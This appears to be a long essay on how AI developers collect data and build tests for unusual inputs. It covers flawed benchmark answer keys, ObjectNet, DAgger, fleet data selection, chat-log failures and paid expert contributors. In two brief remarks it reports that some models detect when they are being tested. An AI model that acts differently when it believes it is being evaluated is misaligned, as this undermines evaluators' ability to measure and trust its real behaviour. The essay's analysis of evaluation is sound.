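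One of the repaired problems required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A specialist in the field might not notice the omission, because everyone in their group uses the same convention. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

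The models still made real mistakes. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions, across all six corrected tests, that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. Sometimes the model worked out everything it needed and then answered a slightly different question. In one case it found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On other questions it overlooked a special case or applied a correct result where it did not hold. For example, it used a rule about the centre of mass to predict where the fragments of a projectile would land, although the fragments could land at different times.

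### The makers' later revisions

HLE-Rolling is a version of HLE that its makers update with corrections and new questions. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 release followed a year of cleaning, with internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set.

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so a developer can see whether a model lacks a skill or a fact. The company's scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with its scores on HLE, partly because it left out the questions with images when it tested models on HLE, and HLE-Diamond includes 272 of them. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial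 Analysis Intelligence Index v5* in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

Replacing easy questions with harder ones is another difficulty filter, so the new questions need more checking than the ones they replace. Artificial Analysis applies a similar filter to CritPt. Its main index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in the test's second version, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models each solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 separate the best models more clearly. But an answer key is very probably right when seven models match it in 35 out of 35 attempts, so this filter removed the problems with the most reliable answers. If four of the 70 problems still had a fault that made models fail them, the filter would have raised the share of flawed problems from 6% to 10%.

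Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading of HLE and several other tests in August and reported slightly higher scores for the same models as a result.

### How long the tests stayed out of reach

When HLE's makers released it in early 2025, o1 scored highest on the full test among the models they tested, at 8%. GPT-5 reached 25.3% later that year. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, according to ddxgz's *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* then listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

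The first and last of these figures are not quite comparable. Tools added about eight points for Opus 4.8. If those tools include web search, a model may find the published questions and answers. Even so, most of the rise must have other causes.

Models may have little room left to improve on the original version. In the Alibaba audit, about a quarter of the questions had a faulty problem or answer, and the best model matched the original answer key on about a fifth of those. A model that matched the key equally often on the faulty questions and answered all the others correctly would score about 79%. This maximum would be lower if many of the uncertain questions are also flawed. A score above it could be a sign that the model has seen the answers, since that is the easiest way to match wrong ones.

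ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved even faster. It tests how efficiently an AI agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. The questions in HLE are hard for almost everyone, but people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Leading models scored under 1%, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes these ARC Prize results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard set-up as 79%. Astra's scores on the two set-ups differ by about 30 points, so a low score can partly reflect the software around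 a model. The same was true of the tests in obscure programming languages, where GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems once it could use tools freely.

### Generalisation and practice

Models may do better on a test of unfamiliar tasks because they have become better at handling unfamiliar tasks, or because those tasks have become familiar to them. The test stays the same while the training distribution changes with each new model, so an input that was out of distribution for one model can be in distribution for its successor.

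HLE's questions and answers have been public since early 2025, so the *Nature* paper separately lists models that came out after the questions did. The makers kept some questions private, partly to check whether models had memorised the public ones, but Scale Labs says it does not currently report scores on the private set.

Those scores would help show how much a model gained from seeing the public questions, but not how much it gained from training on similar ones. If a model got 74% on the public questions and 70% on equally difficult private ones, about four points would probably come from having seen the public questions. But the developer might also have hired experts to write thousands of similar questions for training, which would raise both scores without widening the gap.

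The same uncertainty applies to ARC-AGI-3. Once its format was known, developers could have built their own practice environments and trained agents on them. Outsiders can seldom find out whether they did, because training data is among the topics AI companies disclose least. Such practice is not necessarily cheating. An airline that trains its assistant on fifty kinds of awkward object is doing the same thing, and its customers benefit. But a high score after such practice is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a kind of task nobody had anticipated.

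Practice cannot explain everything, though, because AI models have contributed to proofs of long-standing conjectures in mathematics, and, as Ansari and colleagues point out, a model cannot memorise a solution that does not yet exist. It may still have practised the methods on thousands of related problems, as human mathematicians do. Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents made much less progress and fully solved none of them. The ability to go beyond known answers therefore seems to vary by subject, even among subjects that require similar mathematics.

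The rise in scores most likely reflects both generalisation and practice. Measuring how much each contributed would require training two copies of a strong model identically, except that only one practised on tasks like those in the test. If both improved equally on ARC-AGI-3, practice would have contributed little. The small-model experiments described earlier used this design, but repeating it with a leading model would be very expensive, and only the model's developers could do it.

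### Unpublished tasks from real work

A cheaper check uses tasks that developers have not seen and that were not written as tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

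No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Most of these weaknesses would not show up on HLE, because each question has one short answer and the models don't have to decide what is worth asking.

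The 17-point gap could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra had practised more on tasks like those in the public tests. But even if neither model had practised more, the gap could arise because Epoch's work requires other skills, such as judgement about what matters, and Fable 5.2 has more of them. Epoch's tasks also come from a single organisation, so the gap might be smaller, or reversed, at an airline or a hospital.

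Keeping a task unpublished prevents a model from memorising the answer, but the task may still be in distribution. A report on a data centre, for example, may resemble many reports in a model's training data, even if nobody has published that particular one. Private tasks from real work also look less like tests, which matters because some models detect when they are being tested.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding the mistakes. Researchers found HLE's wrong answers because its makers had published the questions with their solutions. CritPt's official grading service returns only a total score, so Ansari and colleagues could not tell which of the model's correct answers it had rejected. Epoch's grades could contain similar errors, and readers cannot check them.

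The airline could keep its test private and do the auditing itself. Two experienced agents would answer each message separately, without seeing the contributor's answer. If they agreed with each other but not with the contributor, the airline would check the contributor's answer first. The airline should also keep some unusual messages in the test that its assistant already answers correctly, because a test made up only of failures can't show how often the assistant fails on unusual requests.

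## Field collection and observation of systems in use

A contributor who writes a message about travelling with a cello has to imagine the journey. The airline could instead put someone with a camera at the oversized-baggage desk, or let its assistant draft replies to real customers while an experienced agent corrects them. Recordings include details that nobody would think to invent, and using the system with real customers produces situations that nobody planned. But people tend to record whatever is convenient, and data from a running system comes only from its existing users. Much of the effort in field collection therefore goes into choosing what people should record and which moments to keep.

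### Household objects in random rooms

ImageNet, long the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers, consists of photographs that people had posted online. Someone who posts a picture of a chair has usually stood it upright on a floor and photographed it from the front. A classifier can then use the floor as a clue that the picture shows a chair, much as the text classifiers used "nobody" as a clue that a sentence was false.

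*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed such clues by choosing the setting at random. It asked 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object they owned from a list of ten, and a program then picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object, and its outline stayed on the screen while they lined up the shot. A worker might have to lay a teapot on its side in a bedroom and photograph it from above. Because the program chose the room, the room gave a model almost no help in guessing the object.

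Workers also read a one-to-four-word description of each object, almost always without a picture, because a picture of one chair might have led them to look for a similar one. The lists offered objects more often if the collection had few photographs of them, so the easiest objects to find did not dominate the collection.

Each photograph took a worker about a minute and a half, which cost 25 cents at the average wage of $10 an hour. The researchers threw away nearly half of the 95,824 photographs, so each of the 50,000 they kept cost about 48 cents in wages. Many workers who lacked an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers removed these photographs, which made up 23% of submissions, because models recognise such pictures very easily.

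The researchers then tested six classifiers dating from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects. One classifier, ResNet-152, was right 29% of the time overall. It did well on plungers and safety pins but recognised fewer than 5% of plates and pitchers.

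Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the random settings. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. They ranked the rooms separately for each kind of object, with only about 40 photographs per room, and accuracy would differ by roughly ten points between samples that small even if the room had no effect. Other features of the photographs, such as unusual models of an object, may therefore explain more of the drop than the ranking suggests.

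Retraining on a few extra examples recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs of each object, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 of each it reached 50%. On other image collections, eight photographs per object typically add about 37 percentage points. In the letter puzzles described earlier, a model could learn one missing combination from very few examples, but ObjectNet has hundreds of combinations of room, angle and rotation for each object. Retraining more than the last layer might have helped more.

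ObjectNet contains familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements, and hardly any rare objects. The researchers started with 420 common household objects and dropped 52 kinds, such as golf clubs, because too few people had them. They also left out anything dangerous or hard to move. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that the collection therefore has its own biases, towards portable indoor objects that many people own. An airline that used the same method would get pictures of suitcases in odd positions but would miss rare items.

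### Image models since ObjectNet

Recent image models no longer show the 40-point drop that Barbu and colleagues found. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its largest model recognised 88.2% of the ObjectNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object shared with ImageNet, and 85.4% of the ImageNet test photographs. The comparison is not exact, because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 of that collection's categories. Across all 313 kinds of object in ObjectNet, the model recognised 79.0% of the photographs. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared leading image encoders in August 2026, and 88.2% was still the highest score on the shared objects. The paper's own largest model scored 87.0%.

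More varied training data is a likely reason. The *Perception Encoder* model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, which must include many objects in unusual places, so a teapot on a bed may no longer be out of distribution for it. Further training on 22 million videos raised its ObjectNet score by about one point, perhaps because a video often shows the same object from several angles.

The amount of training data doesn't seem to fully explain how accurate a model is on out-of-distribution images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 14 of the 15 most accurate image classifiers on such images had learned from images paired with text. The best of those 14 was right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a large image collection without human labels or captions.

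Current models still do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar images. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as completing jigsaws and counting points. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.6% of the in-distribution questions correctly and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell further, from 71.3% to 48.7%.

### Reading aloud and speaking freely

Speech recognisers are trained mostly on typical speech, so they often mis-transcribe people whose speech is affected by conditions such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Projects that record such speakers have to decide whether to give them a script. Google's Project Euphonia, which began in 2019, relied mainly on people reading phrases from a screen. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois asks people both to read sentences and to answer open questions.

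With a script, the developer knows in advance what the speaker meant to say. This saves transcription, which matters most when an impairment is so severe that a stranger may not understand the words. A script can also cover sounds and words that rarely come up in conversation. But people reading aloud don't search for a word, abandon a sentence halfway or mention the name of their own street. Scripts also exclude some of the people the project is for, since a stroke can affect reading as well as speech.

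Unscripted speech includes the pauses, restarts and personal vocabulary that a speech recogniser has to handle in use. Someone has to transcribe it, and transcribers are most likely to make mistakes on the hardest recordings, which are also the most useful for improving the recogniser. The speaker or a relative can help by checking the transcript. Speakers may also avoid words they find hard to pronounce, so the recordings contain few examples of them. An airline building a telephone assistant could ask each person to describe a recent trip in their own words, and then to read a short list of city names and booking codes that callers have to say.

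A speech recogniser trained on hundreds of people reading the same script may learn the sentences themselves, and then score well on a new speaker who reads them too. The test therefore needs new sentences as well as new speakers.

### Correcting a robot while it acts

A robot's actions change what it sees next, whereas a classifier's output doesn't change the photograph it is labelling. Suppose a person demonstrates how to push a baggage trolley down the middle of a corridor, and a robot learns to copy them. The robot drifts slightly to the left. The person never drifted, so no recording shows how to get back to the middle, and the robot becomes more likely to make another mistake. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step until its first mistake, and gets every step wrong after that, a run of 100 steps will contain about 37 wrong steps on average, compared with one if mistakes had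 no effect on later steps.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy from the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy, and a program records the situations it reaches.
3. The person labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken. When the trolley is close to the left wall, the label is "steer right".
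4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The robot tries again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

With DAgger, the robot's own mistakes lead it to the situations the demonstrations missed, so nobody has to guess what they are. The number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length, provided the person's actions can recover from a mistake fairly quickly, whereas with plain imitation it can grow with the square of the length.

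The person in step 3 has a hard task, because steering well depends on feeling how the trolley responds, which a still picture can't convey. Step 2 also puts a bad policy in control, which is acceptable in an empty corridor but not on a public road. In a common variation, a person watches the robot and takes over when something is about to go wrong. The recordings then show realistic recoveries, but only from the point where the person stepped in. A cautious supervisor will step in early, so the robot learns little about getting out of serious trouble.

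The airline's assistant has the same problem as the trolley robot. Its archive consists of good agents' replies, so it may contain no conversation in which an agent wrongly tells a musician that a cello can go in the overhead locker and then has to correct the mistake. The assistant will make such mistakes itself. If experienced agents review its live conversations and write what it should have said at each turn, the airline will collect examples of recovery that the archive lacks.

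### Remote control, hand-held grippers and video

People can demonstrate a physical task by operating a robot remotely, by doing the task with a hand-held gripper like the robot's, or by using their bare hands while a camera films them.

| Interface | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The robot's own movements and camera views | Places without a robot and, on many systems, the feel of contact |
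| Hand-held gripper | The gripper's path and a close view of the object | Whether a robot's arm could follow that path |
| Video of human hands | Ordinary work by many people in many places | Commands for a robot, and how hard the fingers press |

Remote control is slow, but its recordings don't have to be converted into robot movements, because the robot made the movements itself. It is also the only one of the three methods that lets a person take over partway through a robot's own attempt, as the DAgger variation requires. A person using a hand-held gripper can imitate a robot's failure but has to guess what it would look like.

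Grippers and cameras are much easier to carry into new places than robots, which matters because variety helped more than repetition in the robot experiments described earlier. But the gains from filming more scenes in *EgoVerse* may not fully transfer to robots, since a robot's fingers and joints differ from a person's.

A developer can combine video for breadth, grippers for the tasks that matter most and remote control for situations where the robot still fails. Robots can also practise by themselves, as in the experiments by Korniak and colleagues.

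### How cars select what to upload

A fleet of cars records far more video than anyone could watch or send over a mobile network, and nearly all of it shows ordinary driving. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes how a car could select the useful video by itself.

Suppose a company's driving software has trouble recognising tunnel exits. Engineers gather a small set of pictures, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, some with tunnel exits and some without, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier uses the intermediate output of the neural network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing power. The company sends it wirelessly to the fleet, where it scores camera images. If a score exceeds a threshold, the car uploads the images, along with data such as its speed,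 steering angle and location. People check and label the images, and engineers use them to train a better network for the whole fleet.

According to the patent, cars could start collecting pictures of a new subject, such as cobblestone roads, within minutes. Additional filters can limit uploads to one every half hour, or to times when an automated driving feature has recently been switched off.

The tunnel classifier finds more examples of something an engineer has already named, and would upload anything else only by mistake. The filter for switched-off features can find cases that no engineer had thought of, because a driver may take over from the software in response to one. Drivers also take over for ordinary reasons, such as stopping for coffee, so somebody still has to sort the recordings. If neither the driver nor the software notices a hazard, the car has no signal to trigger an upload.

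The patent describes a design, which may differ from how Tesla's cars work today. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, owners have to opt in to this kind of collection, and cars record the video clips only in limited scenarios. A recording may also miss part of an event because of a weak connection or low battery. Owners who share clips may drive in different places from those who do not.

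### Waymo's rare scenes

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published more about how it selects rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, that the company released to other researchers. Each segment shows something unusual, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter rider falling over. Xu and colleagues estimate that such scenes make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving.

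The researchers explain the figure with a case study of 6,391,012 miles of driving. Software had already labelled the road users and objects in the recordings, so they could write rules for categories such as construction sites, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. The automated search, which also used models that interpret both images and text, kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1% of the total. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is about one in every 3,000 miles driven.

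That 0.03% is the combined share of all the scenes that passed the filters. A particular kind of scene, such as furniture on a motorway, is far rarer. The figure also depends on what the filters can find. If the labelling software misses an object, the rules have nothing to match, and the filters may exclude the scene even though the dataset should contain such failures. One category of hand-picked scenes partly makes up for this.

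As a check, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from several driving datasets on a scale of 0 to 100. Waymo's scenes scored highest throughout, and the rarest tenth of them averaged about 93. This supports the claim that the dataset is unusual, although the ratings are one model's estimates of rarity, not counts of how often such scenes occur.

Rare scenes also make the right answer harder to define. Tests of driving software often measure how closely a planned path matches the one a driver took. But when a scooter rider falls in front of the car, braking and swerving may both be reasonable, and partly leaving the road may be better than staying on it. The researchers therefore had experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 for each critical moment, and they score software by how well its plan matches the highly rated paths. The airline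 could do the same with its strangest messages, where two different replies might both satisfy the customer.

### Simulated scenes

Some events are so rare that even a large fleet may never record them. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, software that generates such events. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The model can therefore draw on videos of tornadoes and elephants, even if no Waymo car has encountered either. Waymo's examples also include a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

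The model produces camera images and lidar data, which consists of distance measurements made with laser light. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to generate what its own sensors would record. An engineer can describe a scene in words, move other vehicles around, or take a real recording and simulate what would have happened if the car had driven differently. The model can also convert dashcam footage from places such as Norway into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

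Simulation can produce a rare scene, such as an encounter with an elephant, without waiting for a car to record one, but somebody still has to think of the scene. Converted dashcam footage and altered recordings depend less on imagination because they start from real events. A simulated animal may also look right but behave unrealistically, and a car trained on it could then wrongly predict what a real one will do. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how much the simulated scenes improve driving on real roads. A useful check would be to generate scenes of a kind that the fleet has recorded a few times, such as furniture falling from a truck, and test whether training on them improves performance on the real recordings.

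### Requests tried on real apps

Contributors who write requests for software often do not know whether it can carry them out. In *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility*, Burns, Arsan and colleagues (2022) therefore had one group explore 125 phone apps and write over 6,100 requests, such as changing a weather app's temperature unit. Other people then tried to carry out requests on real Android phones, which they controlled through a website. If they could not finish, they gave a reason and could add a question they would have asked the user.

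At least five people tried each combination of app and request, and they judged 29.2% of the combinations infeasible. The researchers had deliberately caused many of these failures by pairing requests written for one app with a similar app. But 16.8% of the infeasible combinations paired a request with the app it was written for. In one case, an interactive feature in NASA's app had changed after someone wrote a request about it.

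The researchers then trained a simple program on recordings of people's attempts to predict which requests were impossible. Among the clear-cut cases, it wrongly classified 44% of the impossible requests as possible. An assistant with that weakness might press buttons at random, or report success when nothing had happened. The airline could collect similar examples by having staff try customers' requests in its booking app. They might find that the app can't place a cello in the seat next to its owner, even though the archive has many examples of agents arranging this by telephone.

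### What chat logs add

The people in these projects knew they were supplying data. Users of a chatbot mostly want an answer, so their messages show how often each kind of request comes up. The airline needs these frequencies for the error sum and the Good–Turing estimate, and adversarial collection cannot supply them. Logs also show how people phrase a request when they are in a hurry or don't know the right word, and what they ask after a bad reply.

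The mix of uses depends on where people are. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) describes an analysis by Microsoft researchers of 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. On computers, people mainly used Copilot for work, while on phones they treated it more as someone to talk to. An airline that collected messages only from contributors at desks might miss the kind that travellers type one-handed on their phones at a closed gate.

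Logs can also contain failures that nobody reported. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, labeled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no clear sign of a problem, and in 12% the failure was plainly visible. The rest were mixed.

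Most commonly, the user stopped writing. In other cases, ChatGPT answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the user accepted it. A passenger wrongly told that her cello can travel in the overhead locker may thank the assistant and leave. The conversation looks successful in the log, and the airline discovers the error when she reaches the gate.

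The 79% needs careful interpretation because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, written before the user had seen an answer to complain about. In longer conversations, Potts and Sudhof found an invisible share of 50%, which is a better guide to how often people stay silent when they could object.

Nobody asked the users whether they were satisfied. Opus 4.6 based its verdicts on a short summary of signals, such as frustration, that it and two other models had identified in each conversation. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the verdicts about failure when they used these summaries, compared with 86% when they read the conversations directly. Judges who read the same summary are likely to agree more often, whether or not their verdicts are correct.

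Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, although Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own. The share of failures that were invisible is less informative, because the users could not reply to the new answers.

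### What chat logs leave out

Privacy limits what developers can keep. Microsoft's researchers rightly removed personal details from the Copilot conversations, but those details sometimes make a request unusual. "I'm flying to Oslo with my late father's falcon" becomes much more ordinary without the city, the father or the bird. WildChat's users knew that others would read their conversations, so they presumably avoided some subjects. Potts and Sudhof also excluded conversations that WildChat's makers had labelled as explicit or adversarial, which is sensible for studying everyday use but removes some of the strangest inputs.

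A log also doesn't record the correct answers or why a customer left a chat. The airline could check whether the customer telephoned within an hour of the chat or paid an unexpected fee at the airport. A short survey would help too, although people who have given up on an assistant seldom answer its surveys. Customers who expect the assistant to fail never appear in the log. If musicians warn one another that it is useless with instruments, the log will contain few questions about cellos, and the airline may wrongly conclude that few musicians fly.

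Researchers sometimes fill these gaps by inviting people to chat with a model and judge its answers, but Potts and Sudhof note that evaluators interact with the model very differently from ordinary users. The models may also behave differently, because recent ones often identify test inputs as likely tests, which means that these inputs can differ detectably from real use. The airline can reduce the difference by building part of its test from customers' messages, with their permission, and keeping the typing errors, half-finished questions and misplaced booking codes.

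## Who contributes, what it costs and whether human data is the bottleneck

The airline pays contributors to write messages that its customers have not written yet. But a contributor paid by the message can ask a chatbot for five unusual baggage requests and paste in the result, and the airline then pays for text it could have generated itself almost for free. It could hire specialists instead, at much higher rates. Whether they are worth the money depends partly on how much models still need to learn from people, which AI researchers and commentators dispute.

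### Contributors who use chatbots

Many crowdworkers were using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier that recognises model-written text.

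A larger team repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a chatbot when the instructions didn't mention chatbots. Their classifier had no data on whether workers had copied text, but it flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had and 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting real chatbot use.

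The team then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, one for each combination of three instructions and three levels of inconvenience. The table gives the estimated share of summaries that came from a chatbot.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of chatbots | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
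| Do not use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A plain request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by almost half. The politer request had no clear effect by itself. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points or more, so small differences between cells mean little.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a chatbot is unreliable. Of the 31 who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it. Disabling pasting also removes evidence, because the developer can no longer see who pastes. Obstacles to copying and pasting are probably less effective now than in 2023, since chatbots can read an image of a page and some tools work on selected text without copying. The rates of chatbot use will have changed too, and they were measured on a task that the researchers chose because it was tedious for people and easy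 for a chatbot.

The chatbot summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords, 40.1% compared with 31.2% for the summaries that the classifier judged to be human. They were also more alike, scoring 45.6 on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1. The similarity comparison is partly circular, because a classifier that looks for typical chatbot phrasing will select texts that resemble one another. But if both differences are real, a checker who rewards complete, tidy work will favour the contributors who add the least variety. Forbidding chatbots also had a drawback, since among the summaries judged to be human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept 6.2% fewer keywords.

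When contributors use a chatbot to write their messages, the main problem for an airline that wants unusual ones is that many will be alike. A chatbot asked for an unusual request tends to produce one to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay on training data, describes a quick test in which Claude was free to choose a historical subject for a story and chose the Lighthouse of Alexandria three times out of four. If 60 of the airline's 200 contributors used the same chatbot, and it chose a cello just as often, 45 of them would send in a message about a cello. Training on those messages would teach the assistant more about a request that models already produce readily, and nothing about less predictable ones, such as those involving falcons. The repeats would also lower the share of one-off requests in the collection,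 so a Good–Turing estimate would wrongly suggest that people were running out of new ideas.

Using a chatbot does less harm when the contributor supplies the substance. If an orchestra's tour manager describes a real dispute at a check-in desk and has a chatbot correct the grammar, the airline still gets an account of a real dispute. The airline could therefore ask contributors for details of something that happened to them, then ask a follow-up question about it.

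### The market for expert examples

AI companies now hire large numbers of specialists, mostly through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI. Some write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that a model gets wrong, then correct its answers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. This is adversarial collection in which a professional also supplies the correct answer. Others grade a model's work, as a law professor might mark a junior lawyer's memo.

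Much of the reporting on pay comes from American news organisations. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* repeats figures from Bloomberg. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *"تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه"* (2026) draws on the New York Times and Bloomberg, and Dagens PS draws on Fast Company and Mercor's own pages.

| Contributor | Pay per hour | Reported by |
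|---|---|---|
| Partners in venture-capital firms | Up to $1,000 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Management consultants and investment bankers | $300 to $500 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatrists | Up to $350 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Chemists with advanced degrees | Up to $200 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
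| People who review AI search results | About $50 | Emarat Al Youm |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |

The highest figures are advertised maximums. Mercor puts its average at $105 to $111, and simple tasks across the industry pay $12 to $25. Some people earn much less than advertised. Dagens PS mentions a company that offered Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

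Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, which buys about 36,000 hours of work at $111 an hour. Emarat Al Youm reports that Mercor's network has about 30,000 contractors, while Dagens PS quotes Mercor's chief executive as saying it has over 100,000. If the work were spread evenly, each person would do a little over an hour a day in the smaller network and about 20 minutes in the larger, so most members must work only occasionally.

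Working conditions affect the data as well as the workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes recruitment interviews in which an AI avatar assesses how fluently applicants speak as well as what they know. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. Such screening could turn away people with cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease, whose recordings are the most useful for training speech recognisers. One communications specialist told Bianet that soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Workers under such limits have little time to check their answers, and filtering the data for difficulty then raises the proportion of mistakes.

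Work in any one speciality tends not to last. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said that the model learned from her corrections within weeks, Emarat Al Youm reports. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour. If an expert paid $111 an hour writes one problem an hour, each problem the model can't solve costs $222 when it fails on half of them, and $2,220 when it fails on only one in twenty. These figures exclude the cost of checking the answers.

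### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

The sums involved could mean that AI progress depends on such people. The claim that "data is the bottleneck" can mean either that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training data, or that people have to produce that data and cannot produce enough of it. The first could be true even if the second is false. For instance, the airline's assistant may need a thousand examples about musical instruments before it is reliable, but a program might be able to write and check them.

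In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that models have improved mainly because developers widened and improved their training data, and that models have made little progress in learning more from each example. His evidence includes job listings in which companies seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A person who already knows how to program can learn another programming language without that many teachers.

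Patel also points out that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. His explanation is that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but cannot see how its developer trained it. The lag would also be short if methods spread quickly through publications and staff who change employers, so it is weaker evidence than the job listings.

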